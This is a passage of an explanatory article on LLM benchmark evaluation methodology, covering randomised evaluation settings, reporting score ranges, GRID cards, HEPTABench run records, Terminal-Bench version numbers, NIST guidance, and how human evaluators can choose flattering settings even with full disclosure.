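Li, Wu and colleagues found that about three randomised runs were enough to give an average with a standard deviation of 2 points, compared with six or seven runs when only one setting varied from run to run. Part of this reduction comes from varying more settings rather than from choosing them separately for each question. Rankings also became somewhat more stable. The researchers measured the probability that a change of settings reverses the order of two models, averaged over a range of true gaps between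 them. With all four settings varying, this probability fell by between 12% and 32% on the four benchmarks.

A randomised score is hard to reproduce unless the evaluator publishes the settings for each question and gives every model the same ones. A more serious drawback is that the average doesn't show which setting caused a problem. If the harness records the settings with every answer, the evaluator can compare the marks at each level of a setting afterwards, much as in a balanced design. Without that analysis, the average would hide a broken template, just as averaging over complete runs does.

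Averaging is also unsuitable for some settings. Running some questions with internet access and others without it would produce an average of two different quantities. Randomising a time limit would make some tasks fail only because their limit was too short, which the evaluator could avoid by raising the limit for all tasks.

The general idea is older than this method. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark for multi-document tasks, draws the wording of its instructions at random from a set of paraphrases. This makes the variation part of the benchmark, so individual evaluators don't have to decide whether to include it.

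### A range instead of a single score

*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* proposes that benchmark authors publish the full specification of their procedure and the most important comparisons between settings, and ideally replace the single score with a range of scores over reasonable variations of the procedure. A range shows how much the score depends on the procedure and makes it harder for readers to treat a one-point lead as meaningful.

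The width of a reported range depends on which settings the evaluator included. Adding configurations can widen the gap between the lowest and highest scores but never narrow it, so a thorough evaluator's results can look less stable than a careless one's. In SafetyRepro, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 14.0% and 69.3% on TruthfulQA across 48 configurations, with an average of 54.0%. A reader can't tell from those numbers whether the 14.0% came from a reasonable configuration or one that nobody should use.

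Separate score ranges for each model can also make a clear ranking look uncertain. Suppose model A scores 50% under one template and 70% under another, while model B scores 45% and 65%. The ranges mostly overlap, but A leads by 5 points under both templates. The range of A's lead is more useful for comparing the models than the two separate ranges.

A good compromise is to publish one score, either from the nominal settings or averaged over the settings that have no right value, along with the spread across configurations and a list of those configurations. The evaluator should keep this spread separate from the statistical uncertainty, because adding questions would reduce the uncertainty but not the differences between templates.

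### Reporting the settings

Evaluators also need a way to record their choices. Three recent schemes solve different parts of this problem.

In SafetyRepro, Li and colleagues designed the GRID card to accompany a score. It lists the value of every setting, the score, and the lowest, average and highest scores across a named set of configurations. It also shows how often the ranking changes and how often a model passes a given threshold. The pass rate can matter a great deal to a regulator or customer. Mistral scored above 50% on TruthfulQA in 24 of the 48 configurations and below it in the other 24, so if a rule had required 50%, whether Mistral passed would have depended on the choice of settings. The card also lists what the evaluator did not vary.

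For each run, HEPTABench saves the settings that the experimenter requested and, where possible, those that took effect, such as the exact version of the model behind a general name. It also saves the agent's actions, its output files and the evidence for each mark, and it records infrastructure failures separately from wrong answers. Other researchers can then change the marking scheme and regrade the old output without paying for new runs. Menzo and colleagues acknowledge that a complete specification won't make an agent repeat the same steps.

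The difference between requested and actual settings matters. An early version of the SafetyRepro software shortened overlong prompts by cutting text from the end, where the question was, so models in some runs with several worked examples never received the question. A card that listed "five worked examples" would have been accurate but would not have helped anyone find the fault. Li and colleagues discovered it when reviewing their code and repeated the experiment.

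Terminal-Bench's version numbers, mentioned earlier, tell evaluators what to do with old results when the benchmark changes. The full scheme has three numbers.

| Number that increases | Typical change | What happens to old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | new tasks, different prompts, tools or resources | run the agents again |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | a correction to the tests that mark the work | mark the saved work again |
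| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | documentation, or fixing the version of an external program | keep the old scores |

Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* recommends trying these in order of cost: reuse results if possible, then regrade, and rerun only if necessary. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes a task whose instructions asked for PostgreSQL, a database system, while its tests expected Spark SQL, a different one. Under the *Continuous Benchmarks* rule, correcting only the tests would call for a regrade, but rewriting the instructions would require new runs, because the agents in the earlier runs followed the old instructions.

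A benchmark's version number does not cover the evaluator's own choices. Two laboratories can both correctly report a score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 while using different scaffolds, providers and output token limits. An evaluator could give the whole protocol, including these settings, its own version number and use the ruggedness test to help assign it. Changing a setting with a proven effect would increase the first part of the number, while a change within the tolerance would increase only the third part and leave old scores comparable.

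The three schemes work well together. A GRID card gives a reader the main choices and their consequences, HEPTABench's records let another researcher investigate a suspicious result, and a version number shows whether two scores can be compared. None of them is enough to reproduce a score in different software, as SafetyRepro's comparison of three packages showed. A report should therefore also name the package and its version, and preferably link to the task's code.

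Official guidance is still voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary. The NAAIMES document does not cover the interpretation of results. It refers readers with questions about scaffolds and sandboxes to the NIST draft and to an example protocol by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistical models for benchmark uncertainty described earlier.

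### Flattering settings, honestly disclosed

Complete disclosure does not prevent an evaluator from choosing settings that favour a particular model. Someone promoting Qwen could try all 48 configurations in the SafetyRepro data, publish the TruthfulQA score of 69.3%, which is 15 points above the average, and describe the settings truthfully. An evaluator could also choose settings that improve a model's ranking, as the XSTest results showed.

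Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own card can be abused in this way. The person making a claim is meant to report the range of scores across neighbouring configurations, but also chooses those configurations. Someone with a fragile result could choose ones that barely differ from the original.

The best defence is to fix the set of configurations before seeing any scores. SafetyRepro did this with time-stamped rules for the settings, the excluded combinations and the formula for the reversal rate. Li and colleagues also list what they decided afterwards, including the pass thresholds and a smaller set of configurations used as a check, so readers can judge which results could reflect choices made after seeing the scores.

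A time-stamped file doesn't stop an evaluator from running the experiment privately, finding the favorable settings and only then writing the rules. Li and colleagues note that they did not register their rules with an outside body, and that a version of the card for official use would need an authority other than the person making the claim. The benchmark's maintainers could be that authority and publish one set of configurations for everyone. They could also draw the configurations at random after a developer has submitted a model, so the developer could not choose them.

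A setting fixed in advance, such as a token limit, can turn out to be wrong for a new model. The evaluator should then correct it, rerun every model the change could affect, and publish both sets of scores with the reason for the change, so that readers can see whether the correction helps only the model the evaluator favours.
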